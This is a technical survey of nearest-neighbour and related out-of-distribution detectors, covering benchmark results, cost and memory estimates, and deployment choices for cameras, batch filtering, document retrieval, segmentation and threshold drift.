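| OOD set | k-NN | k-NN plus length |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| NINCO | 79.6% | 81.8% |
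| iNaturalist | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Textures | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| Average | 82.4% | 85.4% |

The paper gives the second average as 86.4%, but its entries average 85.4%, so the gain is about three points, not four. Even that may be optimistic, because the paper reports the best result from four weights tried for the length term. Length also doesn't explain most of the near-OOD problem, since adding it barely helped on SSB-hard.

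On CIFAR-10, adding feature length to NCI did not change its average. Energy and SCALE both depend on feature length, so this fits their weaker results on CIFAR-10.

Another likely reason is that ImageNet classes form looser clusters. Liu and Qin cite earlier measurements in which the ratio of between-class to within-class spread is higher for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet. With 1,000 overlapping classes, an unfamiliar object is much more likely to land near some stored example. The comparison can't show that the number of classes is responsible, though, because the two tests also differ in image size, network and classification accuracy, which is 95% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet.

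k-NN also ignores the boundaries between classes. Park and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. The fox's features may lie as close to the stored dogs as those of another dog do, so k-NN accepts it. If the features also lie near the cat–dog boundary, the classifier's confidence is low, and a confidence score can catch the fox. Far from the training data the situation is reversed, because confidence can be very high there while the k-NN distance is large.

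NCI without its length term partly tests this explanation, since it ignores feature length, as k-NN does, but uses the weights of the predicted class. Its average AUROC on ImageNet was 84.4%, about two points above k-NN's. It did better than k-NN on four of the five sets and worse on textures, as the explanation predicts. Class information therefore seems to help, but only modestly.

Using ImageNet validation data, Wang and Xiao scored each image by its similarity to five stored features from each class, which gave an AUROC of 87.1%. Replacing the five features with a single average direction raised it to 90.2%. Their score is not the k-NN distance, but the result suggests that a class average can be more informative than a few individual examples.

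None of this explains why k-NN was also the best detector for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10. The simplest guess is that the ten class clusters are tight enough to leave gaps even between similar-looking objects.

### How training changes the result

If loose clusters are part of the problem, supervised contrastive training should help most where k-NN is weak. Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this: with supervised contrastive training, FPR95 fell from 59.8% to 30.2% on iNaturalist and by about 20 points on both scene datasets, but rose from 10.9% to 15.6% on textures.

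They also report that k-NN with contrastive training beat the best alternative, ODIN on the network with ordinary training, by 18 points. This comparison changes both the network and the detector. The only other detector they tested on the contrastive ImageNet network was SSD+, which had an average FPR95 of 63.2%, against 38.5% for k-NN. They did not test energy on that network, so we can't tell how much of the 18 points comes from the nearest-neighbour score.

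Even with contrastive training, detectors miss more near-OOD inputs than far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, k-NN's FPR95 averaged 11.1% across the five main OOD test sets but was 38.8% on CIFAR-100. SSD+ did worse on CIFAR-100, at 45.5%.

### How architecture changes the result

Liu and Qin repeated their ImageNet test with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin v2. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five OOD sets.

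| Network | ID accuracy | k-NN | ViM | ASH | SCALE | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 82.6% | 84.4% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 91.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Swin v2 | 82.9% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 56.6% | 76.7% | 81.0% |

Changing the network often matters more than changing the detector. Every detector did better on the ViT than on the ResNet-50 and much worse on the Swin, although the Swin is the most accurate classifier of the three. ASH fell from 93.1% to 56.6%, close to chance. A builder therefore can't choose a network for OOD detection by its accuracy, or assume that a detector will keep its rank on another network.

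Some entries in the published version of this comparison are wrong. For the ViT, the AUROC on textures repeats the OpenImage-O value for every detector except ViM. For the Swin, k-NN's AUROC on OpenImage-O repeats its FPR95. The averages do not match these entries and appear to have been calculated from the correct values. For k-NN, those would be AUROCs of about 90.8% on textures with the ViT and 83.6% on OpenImage-O with the Swin. If so, k-NN loses most of its special strength on textures when the network is a ViT.

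The ranking of detectors can also reverse between two networks with the same name. Sun and colleagues found that k-NN beat the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B/16, with an average FPR95 of 38% against 63%. Park and colleagues found the reverse on a ViT-B/16, with 54% for k-NN and 39% for Mahalanobis. Their tests share four OOD sets, and the fifth set in Park and colleagues' test is not enough to explain the difference, so the networks' weights or the implementations must have differed.

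Damaged images change the ranking again. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* applies 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur, to both ID and OOD images. On ImageNet with a RegNet, a convolutional network, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports the following average AUROC:

| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| SCALE | 87.0% | 78.1% |
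| Mahalanobis++ | 90.5% | 62.0% |
| k-NN | 75.9% | 37.8% |

An AUROC of 37.8% means that corrupted ID images were usually farther from the bank's features than corrupted OOD images were. The bank held features of clean images, so corruption could move ID inputs away from it. k-NN did not collapse this way with CIFAR-100 as ID. Its AUROC fell from 81.2% to 65.4% but stayed above that of MSP, which fell from 75.3% to 61.6%.

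### Combining neighbours with confidence

Since confidence works better near class boundaries and distance works better far from the data, a detector can use both. Park and colleagues do this in NNGuide, which multiplies the input's confidence by a guidance term based on its neighbours. Let s(x) be the negative energy of the input, and let s_i be the negative energy of stored example i, calculated during setup. The score is

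S(x) = s(x) × G(x)

G(x) = average of s_i × cos(z_i, z) over the k stored examples where this product is largest

A stored example therefore needs both high similarity and high confidence to count as a neighbour. The following invented case has three stored examples with confidences of 14, 12 and 5, and uses k = 2.

| Input | Own confidence | Similarity to the three examples | Confidence × similarity | Guidance | Score |
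|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 12 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 | 12.6, 10.2, 3.0 | 11.4 | 137 |
| Near-OOD | 6 | 0.88, 0.85, 0.95 | 12.3, 10.2, 4.8 | 11.3 | 68 |
| Far-OOD | 15 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 7.0, 5.4, 2.0 | 6.2 | 93 |

Confidence alone ranks the far-OOD input highest. Plain k-NN with k = 2 ranks the near-OOD input highest, because its second-largest similarity is 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ID input. NNGuide ranks the ID input highest. It also ignores the near-OOD input's closest neighbour, an odd training image on which the classifier had low confidence.

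A program can multiply each stored unit-length vector by its confidence in advance, so NNGuide needs no more arithmetic in the search than k-NN. The scaled vectors differ in length, so the index must rank them by dot product. Euclidean distance would give a different order.

With a random 1% bank and k = 10, NNGuide had the following average FPR95 on five ImageNet OOD sets.

| Network | k-NN | Energy | ViM | NNGuide |
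|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| MobileNet | 74.2% | 88.7% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.5% | 38.4% | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| RegNet | 31.3% | 24.7% | 21.4% | 16.5% |

NNGuide improves on k-NN and energy by a large margin, but on two of the networks it improves only slightly on ViM, a single-pass detector. On the ResNet-50, ViM's AUROC was slightly higher than NNGuide's (93.0% against 92.9%). On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, NNGuide lowered energy's FPR95 only from 66.3% to 64.6%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor features and poor confidence, since NNGuide needs both to be good.

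In an ablation of NNGuide on the ResNet-50, simply multiplying the k-NN and energy scores gave an FPR95 of 33.5%. The guidance term alone, without the input's own confidence, gave 30.3%, so much of the gain over k-NN comes from weighting the stored examples. NNGuide without that weighting gave 36.2%.

None of the five OOD sets is SSB-hard or NINCO, so the test provides little evidence about the inputs on which k-NN did worst. The RegNet result also conflicts with a later one. Park and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95.9% for NNGuide, but *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports 70.1% on a RegNet of the same design. The two tests share four of their five OOD sets, and the fifth can't explain the whole gap. Whatever it scored on the fifth, NNGuide must have averaged at least 94.9% on the shared sets in Park and colleagues' test and at most 87.6% in the later one. Different weights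 are a plausible cause, because PyTorch offers several for this network.

### Combining two distances

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines k-NN with a Mahalanobis distance instead of a confidence score. The k-NN distance uses the unit-length penultimate features, while the Mahalanobis distance uses two numbers per activation layer, the smallest and largest values that enter it. These values restore some of the information about magnitude that scaling to unit length removes.

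Setup for the Mahalanobis part transforms these numbers to make their distributions more symmetric, standardises them, and calculates one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole training set. It then adds a constant of 1 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix to stabilise its inverse. If M is the resulting distance and r_k is the k-NN distance, the score simplifies to

S = −√n × ln(r_k) − M² / 2 + a constant

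where n is the number of features. The constant is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. The form makes sense if we read both terms as logarithms of estimated densities. Under the k-NN density formula given earlier, the logarithm of the density falls by roughly n × ln(r_k). COMBOOD uses √n instead, which stops the k-NN term from overwhelming the other one. With n = 512, doubling the k-NN distance lowers the score by 16, whereas a factor of n would lower it by 355.

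Rajasekaran and colleagues report these average AUROC values:

| ID dataset | OOD group | k-NN | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | near | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | far | 98.0% | 98.4% |

COMBOOD beats k-NN in five of the six groups, but nearly all its gain on far-OOD inputs in the CIFAR tests comes from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. AUROC on SVHN rose from 92.7% to 99.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID and from 84.2% to 97.7% with CIFAR-100. Without SVHN, the average gain would be 0.1 points in both cases, because losses on handwritten digits offset gains on textures.

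COMBOOD's gains on ImageNet are small, and the comparison leaves out SCALE and ASH, which were far ahead of k-NN in Liu and Qin's table. Until someone compares COMBOOD with SCALE on the newer OOD sets, the case for a full search plus a second distance on ImageNet is weak. COMBOOD looks more promising for documents. In a test on 500 document images, it made 39 errors and k-NN made 79.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

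Papers define "near-OOD" differently, so two near-OOD figures are comparable only if they come from the same datasets. The COMBOOD paper's ImageNet near-OOD group includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which OpenOOD v1.5 counts as far-OOD. This largely explains why k-NN's near-OOD average is 80.8% in the COMBOOD paper and 71.1% in OpenOOD v1.5.

Some OOD sets also contain ID objects. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. If 10% of an OOD set showed ID classes, a perfect detector would accept 95% of those images, so its FPR95 would be 9.5% instead of zero. Its AUROC would be 95% instead of 100%, because it could not separate the mislabelled images from other ID images. Contamination therefore hides differences between good detectors.

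The ID test set contains errors too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had given none of the 1,000 class labels. They found that 655 clearly showed something outside those classes, 962 did show an ImageNet class, and 980 were too ambiguous to settle. A benchmark that treats all 50,000 validation images as ID penalises a detector for correctly flagging any of the 655. If a detector flagged a third of them, those images would make up about 9% of the 2,500 false alarms that the 95% rule allows.

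Images from other sources can also differ from ImageNet in style or composition, and a detector may flag them for those differences rather than for their unfamiliar class. Close-up photographs of surfaces differ in this way, so k-NN's success on textures may not carry over to unfamiliar objects photographed in the usual way.

Tuning is another source of bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers chose their detectors' settings using the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate validation images, but for ImageNet these come from OpenImage-O, which is also a test set. The chosen settings may therefore suit that set slightly better than the others.

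### Large pretrained networks

Better features help k-NN considerably. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests it with DINOv2 features and ImageNet as ID. The average FPR95 was 28.3%, about half of what Sun and colleagues measured on the same four OOD sources for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. FPR95 was only 5.7% on iNaturalist but 28.0% on textures, which is higher than with the ResNet-50. MCM, a softmax score for CLIP (a network trained to match images with text), averaged 42.7%, but both the network and the detector again differ in that comparison.

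k-NN has no clear lead over other detectors when they are compared on the same network. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) compares several detectors on DINOv2 networks trained with cross-entropy. For OOD inputs from the same domain as the training data, MSP, energy, NCI, k-NN and Mahalanobis all had an AUROC between 74% and 76%. The choice of detector mattered mainly for inputs from other domains, which were easier to detect. On those, AUROC ranged from 82.0% for MSP to 93.4% for Mahalanobis, with k-NN at 91.0%.

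Rozumnyi and colleagues made a new OOD set from their 655 images and tested 21 detectors on it, including k-NN, SCALE, ViM and NNGuide, with eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The images are hard because people had mistaken each one for an ImageNet class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed. The Mahalanobis family gave the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks, each time with unit-length features.

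Even the best of these combinations, relative Mahalanobis++ on the very large DINOv3-7B, accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. With the ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2%. No combination in the study, including those with vision-language models, accepted fewer than 51%. The best detector beat the runner-up by only 2.8 points on DINOv3-7B and 2.1 points on the ResNet-50. With 655 images, an FPR95 near 64% has a margin of error of almost four points, so differences this small are weak grounds for preferring one detector to another.

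## Choosing a detector for a particular system

Choosing a detector should start with the system that will use it, because a few facts about that system rule out most candidates before any testing.

### Six questions in order

The first five questions remove detectors that cannot work in the system. The sixth compares those that remain.

1. Does the model produce logits? If not, MSP, energy, SCALE and fDBD are unavailable. A nearest-neighbour search still works, and so does a Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean of the training features.
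2. How many milliseconds and megabytes are free? If the full feature bank is too large or takes too long to read, try a 1% sample before anything more complicated.
3. Do inputs arrive singly or in batches? A bank that is too slow to search for single inputs may be fast enough for large batches.
4. May the system store training features? If it may store only averages, fDBD, NCI and the Mahalanobis distance remain. If it may store nothing, ASH, SCALE and ClaFR remain.
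5. How often does the network change? Frequent changes favour detectors that are quick to set up again.
6. Which OOD inputs matter most? A few hundred realistic examples, run through the actual network, are a better guide than a published ranking.

A random 1% bank is a reasonable k-NN candidate for that final test. *MahaVar* (2026), which proposes a variant of the Mahalanobis score, uses a 1% bank for k-NN in all its comparisons. Its k, chosen on validation data, is 3 for every ImageNet network.

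### A camera on a small device

A camera that records 17 frames per second leaves 58.8 ms to process each frame. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) describes a compressed detector that took 58.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator chip. The detector was a separate network, so it left only 0.5 ms per frame for any other work on the same hardware.

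*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a separate detector a wrapper and one that uses the main model's features a filter. A filter is more efficient, but it depends on how well the main model works, whereas a wrapper's result is independent of that model. When one network already takes up most of the time available for each frame, only a filter is practical.

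Suppose the camera reads memory at 4 GB/s and runs a MobileNetV2 with 1,280 features, trained on 100 classes of 1,300 images each. With 32-bit numbers, its options are as follows.

| Detector | Stored data | Minimum reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, ASH | none | – |
| NCI | 5.5 KB | about 0.001 ms |
| k-NN, random 1% | 6.7 MB | 1.7 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 7.1 MB | 1.8 ms |
| k-NN, full bank | 666 MB | 166 ms |

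The full bank would miss the deadline by a wide margin, but the 1% bank takes slightly less time and memory than the Mahalanobis distance. A large bank can also need more memory than the device has. In a benchmark of devices for monitoring buildings and bridges, *Secure Edge Computing Reference Architecture for Data-driven Structural Health Monitoring* (2025) reports that k-NN failed to run on a BeagleBone AI-64 and used a lot of memory on a Raspberry Pi 4.

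Microcontrollers have even less memory. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) measured three small networks on two microcontrollers and found that the networks needed 76 to 254 KB of working memory. Even the 1% bank is 26 times the largest of those figures, but NCI's 5.5 KB could fit.

On a MobileNet, k-NN detects out-of-distribution inputs better than energy does, but not better than every single-pass method. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, average AUROC on a MobileNet was 75.0% for energy, 81.9% for k-NN, 82.9% for ASH and 83.6% for ClaFR. ASH is therefore a sensible first choice for this camera, and k-NN with the 1% bank is an alternative to test.

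The usual threshold, which flags 5% of ordinary frames, would be a nuisance here because it would raise about 51 false alarms a minute. Requiring several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would remove many of them, though fewer than if the frames were independent, because an odd-looking scene usually lasts for more than one frame.

### A batch filter in a data centre

Now suppose a team wants to remove OOD images from a collection of 10 million before labelling it, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a T4 GPU. At the measured 6.85 ms per image, running the network takes 19 hours. In large batches, searching the full bank adds at least 1.8 hours, and searching a 1% sample of it adds about a minute.

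Memory use needs more care than running time. *OODD* (2025) uses batches of 512 and calculates similarities by matrix multiplication on the GPU, which it describes as faster and more memory-efficient than Faiss's exact index. With the full ImageNet bank, the similarities for one batch take up 2.6 GB on top of the bank.

More elaborate neighbour searches can also be fast. *From Global to Local* (2023) compares images at several scales and reports 1.51 ms per image on an RTX 3090 with all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images in the bank. At that rate, 10 million images would take 4.2 hours.

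Since the team's system can run any of these detectors, the choice should depend on accuracy. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE does better than k-NN in the published results, so the team has little reason to use nearest-neighbour search. For a network with a few tightly clustered classes, as on CIFAR-10, k-NN is the better starting point. The team could also run both and compare which inputs they flag, because both use the same forward pass.

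The number of flagged images may be a bigger problem than the computation. If nearly all the images are ID, a threshold that accepts 95% of them discards about 500,000 good ones. Accepting 99% would cut that to about 100,000 but let more OOD images through.

### A document-retrieval system

Some question-answering systems search a collection of documents for text similar to the question and give the results to a language model. If no document covers the question, the model may still write a fluent answer from loosely related text. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for deciding whether such a system should answer.

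An encoder turns each text into an embedding, a feature vector of 768 numbers. Excluding the time to compute the question's embedding, k-NN with k = 3 took an average of 27.2 microseconds per query over 300 samples. GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds to judge the question.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do not state the size of the bank used for this timing. Two of their datasets contained only 515 queries about COVID-19 vaccines and 629 question-and-answer pairs about substance use. A bank of 629 embeddings occupies 1.9 MB, which the desktop CPU considered earlier could read in 25 microseconds, so the reported time is plausible for a bank of about that size. An exact search of one million documents would take that CPU at least 40 ms.

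A large retrieval system can avoid the delay of a separate nearest-neighbour search because it already searches its index for every question. That search returns distances along with the documents, so the OOD check only has to compare one of those distances with a threshold.

This works only if the detector and the retriever use the same embeddings. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used one encoder for detection and another for retrieval, so their system would have to embed each question twice. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, reports that one embedding takes about 2 ms on an Apple M4 Pro chip, roughly 70 times as long as the 27.2-microsecond search.

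The search was accurate on ordinary questions but much less so on hostile ones. The table gives the share of questions classified correctly.

| Test | k-NN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Substance use | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| StackExchange | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| MS MARCO | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| COVID-19, generated attacks | 74.3% | 94.4% |
| COVID-19, messages from 4chan | 70.6% | 76.1% |
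| Substance use, generated attacks | 77.1% | 66.2% |

In the first four rows, the OOD questions came from other subjects. The generated attacks included questions close in topic to the stored documents, such as "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?" A small distance shows that a question is on the right subject, but not that the documents can answer it.

The distance check is still worth including because it adds almost no computation, but it isn't enough on its own for a high-stakes system. Using a slower judge such as GPT-4o helps only partly. On 150 OOD questions, GPT-4o caught 89 and a fast statistical detector caught 48. That comparison did not include k-NN.

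### Models without a classifier

Retrieval encoders and many other models have no class scores. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that MSP and energy are unsuitable for summarisation and translation models. This rules out logit scores but does not make a nearest-neighbour search necessary, since the paper also uses the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline for these models.

Kazanskii and Kasianov recommend their neighbour score for retrieval systems and self-supervised models because it needs neither labels nor logits. When a classifier is available, ignoring it can reduce detection accuracy. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects, their score had an AUROC of 85.1% with DINOv2 features, compared with 90.0% for the energy score on a ResNet-101. The networks differed, so the logits may not account for the whole gap.

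### Showing a reviewer the closest examples

A nearest-neighbour detector can show a reviewer which training images were closest to a flagged input. Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, list this explainability among the method's benefits, but they did not test whether it helps reviewers.

A ResNet-50 was trained on 13,500 satellite and aerial images of urban scenes and tested on rural ones. With the best network for this test, FPR95 was 20% for k-NN and 54% for MSP. The full feature bank occupies 111 MB, so a system of this kind can search all of it. The comparison did not include newer single-pass detectors.

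A system can show reviewers the training images closest to an input without using a k-NN detector. It can detect OOD inputs with a fast score, then search the full bank only for the inputs a person will review. That search can take a second without delaying detection. Searching the full bank also gives more useful examples than searching a small sample, since a random 1% bank has only a 1% chance of containing the closest training image.

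### Segmentation needs thousands of queries per image

A segmentation network assigns each part of an image a label, such as road, car or pedestrian. To find unknown objects, a detector has to score each location separately. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) does this for driving scenes with a bank of 100,000 features and k = 3.

For an image of 1,280 × 720 pixels, their vision transformer produces a grid of 45 × 80 feature vectors, or 3,600 queries. With 768 features, the search takes

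3,600 × 100,000 × 768 = 276 billion multiply-adds

This is 105 times as much as one query of the full ImageNet bank. Because all the queries arrive together, the limit is now arithmetic rather than reading the bank, and the arithmetic takes at least 68 ms on a T4. The distances for one image occupy 1.4 GB. A Mahalanobis distance with 19 classes would need only about 2.2 billion multiply-adds for the whole image.

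The total depends considerably on the network. MiT, another transformer in the study, produces a 23 × 40 grid of 512-dimensional vectors, which cuts the search to 47 billion multiply-adds. Detection was still improving with a million stored vectors, but Galesso and colleagues considered the search too computationally demanding at that size.

For driving scenes, the nearest-neighbour search can be worth the computation. Galesso and colleagues tested it on RoadAnomaly, a set of road photographs with unexpected objects. They measured average precision, which summarises what share of flagged pixels are truly anomalous across different thresholds. With a small vision transformer, energy scored 56% and k-NN scored 79%. With a ResNet-50, energy scored 29% and k-NN scored 28%, but rescaling both scores and adding them raised average precision to 34%.

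The method is weaker on small obstacles. Each feature vector in the 45 × 80 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a small object shares its vector with the road around it. On a benchmark of road obstacles, the combined score had an average precision of 73%, compared with 86% for a method trained with synthetic anomalies. A builder concerned about road debris should therefore test the method on small objects before adding the computation of the search.

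### Searching only the doubtful cases

When a full search is too slow, a two-stage detector can reserve it for difficult inputs. A cheap score accepts inputs above a high cut-off, rejects those below a low one, and forwards the rest to the search. The average time per input is then

expected time = cheap score + share forwarded × search time

Suppose a two-stage detector processes single images on a T4. It computes the energy score for every image in 0.01 ms, then runs the full ImageNet search, which takes 35 ms, on 20% of them. The average added time is 0.01 + 0.2 × 35 ≈ 7 ms per image.

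*The Alignment Tax* gives the same formula for any number of stages. In its tests on language models, the first check forwarded 42.6% of queries, and the whole sequence needed 28% less computation than running every check.

The average can be misleading, because every forwarded image is still delayed by 35 ms. If that delay is too long for a camera with a strict deadline, the first stage doesn't help. It also saves little time on small batches. If it forwards 11 images from a batch of 54, the processor must still read the whole bank, which takes the same 35 ms as searching for all 54. In a batch of 200, forwarding only 40 images cuts the minimum time from 130 to 35 ms.

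A 1% bank adds only 0.35 ms for every image, so two stages make sense only if the full bank detects noticeably more.

The main weakness of running a faster score before the k-NN search is that the search can't catch OOD inputs the first score accepts. If the first stage accepts 30 of 100 OOD inputs, rejects 40 and forwards 30, the system misses 30 even if the search is perfect. Energy is a risky first stage because it can accept inputs that k-NN would reject as too far from the training data.

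*WebOverlay* (2026) measured this loss in a different task, the detection of pop-ups that cover web pages. On 2,364 pages, the first stage had to forward 98.9% of pages to the second stage to keep every pop-up. Forwarding 88.6% kept 95.0% of the pop-ups, and forwarding 36.4% kept 60.2%. The paper recommends running the second stage on every page unless the system is overloaded.

When a detector runs several checks in sequence, an input rejected by an early check never reaches the later ones. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) applies such a sequence to photographs of monuments. It achieved an AUROC of 96.4% but accepted only 76% of the genuine inputs. The paper advises measuring how many genuine inputs each stage rejects.

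*MOOD* (2021) reports a better result from applying the idea inside the network. It detects easy OOD images from early layers and sends only harder ones deeper, which cut computation by up to 71% and improved detection over methods that use the final output. *Adaptive AI* (2026) used early exits to save 41% of a MobileNetV2's operations, with about a 1% drop in accuracy. However, an image that exits early never gets a final feature vector, so a k-NN detector would need a separate bank and threshold for each exit.

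None of these tests uses a feature-bank search as the second stage, so anyone building such a cascade has to measure the loss in detection. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) warns that the stages may make related errors because some samples are hard for all of them, and suggests checking how strongly their predictions correlate. A direct check is to compute both scores on every test input and count the OOD inputs that the first stage accepts but the second would have caught.

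The two stages also share one allowance for false alarms. Suppose the system must accept 95% of ID inputs. If the first stage rejects 2% of them and forwards 20% to the search, the search can reject another 3% of all ID inputs. That 3% is 15% of the forwarded ID inputs, so the builder must set the second threshold on forwarded inputs alone.

### Rebuilding after a model update

Every model update requires a new bank and threshold. At 6.85 ms per image, running all the ImageNet training images through a ResNet-50 on a T4 takes 2.4 hours. A random 1% bank needs only 12,812 images, which take 88 seconds, and the 10,000 held-out images for the threshold take another 69 seconds. A team that updates its network every day therefore has a second reason to prefer a random sample.

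A detector's statistics can also come from a sample of the training features. *MahaVar* calculates ViM's directions from 200,000 of them, which would take 23 minutes. SCALE and ASH need only a new threshold.

The safest way to release an update is to package the network, bank, k and threshold under one version number. Otherwise, a server could load the new network with the old bank and produce meaningless distances without an error message.

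In a retrieval system, the encoder may stay the same for years while the collection grows. Adding documents can shorten a question's distance to its k-th neighbour but never lengthen it, so a fixed threshold gradually accepts more questions. Some of those questions have become answerable, but the builder should recheck the threshold after a large addition.

### Privacy of the stored features

A feature bank can be a privacy risk because each vector describes one training example. Deleting the original images does not make the vectors anonymous, and showing a reviewer the nearest training images reveals those images directly.

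Class means combine many examples, so they expose less about each, but the mean of a class with one image is that image's feature vector. If someone asks for their data to be removed, deleting their vectors from the bank is easy, but the network's weights will still reflect their images until the team retrains it without them.

### Signs that the threshold has drifted

A threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs at launch may no longer do so after a change of camera, season or users. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) describes the same problem in networks with early exits, where a cut-off chosen on a small validation set can fail once the inputs change.

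The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of flagged inputs. If a system receives 10,000 independent ID inputs a day, it should flag about 500, and with random variation the number will usually fall between 457 and 543. A jump to 700 could mean that ordinary inputs have changed or that more OOD inputs are arriving. A random sample of the flagged inputs will usually show which.

Averaging the score over many inputs can reveal changes that individual alarms miss. Kazanskii and Kasianov's neighbour score barely separated ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes, from ImageNet (AUROC 58.7%). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. The average over 1,000 inputs varies by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so a shift of that size would be obvious in the average.

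Once ordinary inputs have changed, the builder needs to set a new threshold using recent inputs that someone has confirmed as ID. *TCUQ* (2025) recalibrates automatically and continuously on microcontrollers. But a system that always adjusts its threshold to flag 5% of recent inputs would treat a steady flow of OOD inputs as normal, so a person should check a sample of recent inputs before the new threshold takes effect.
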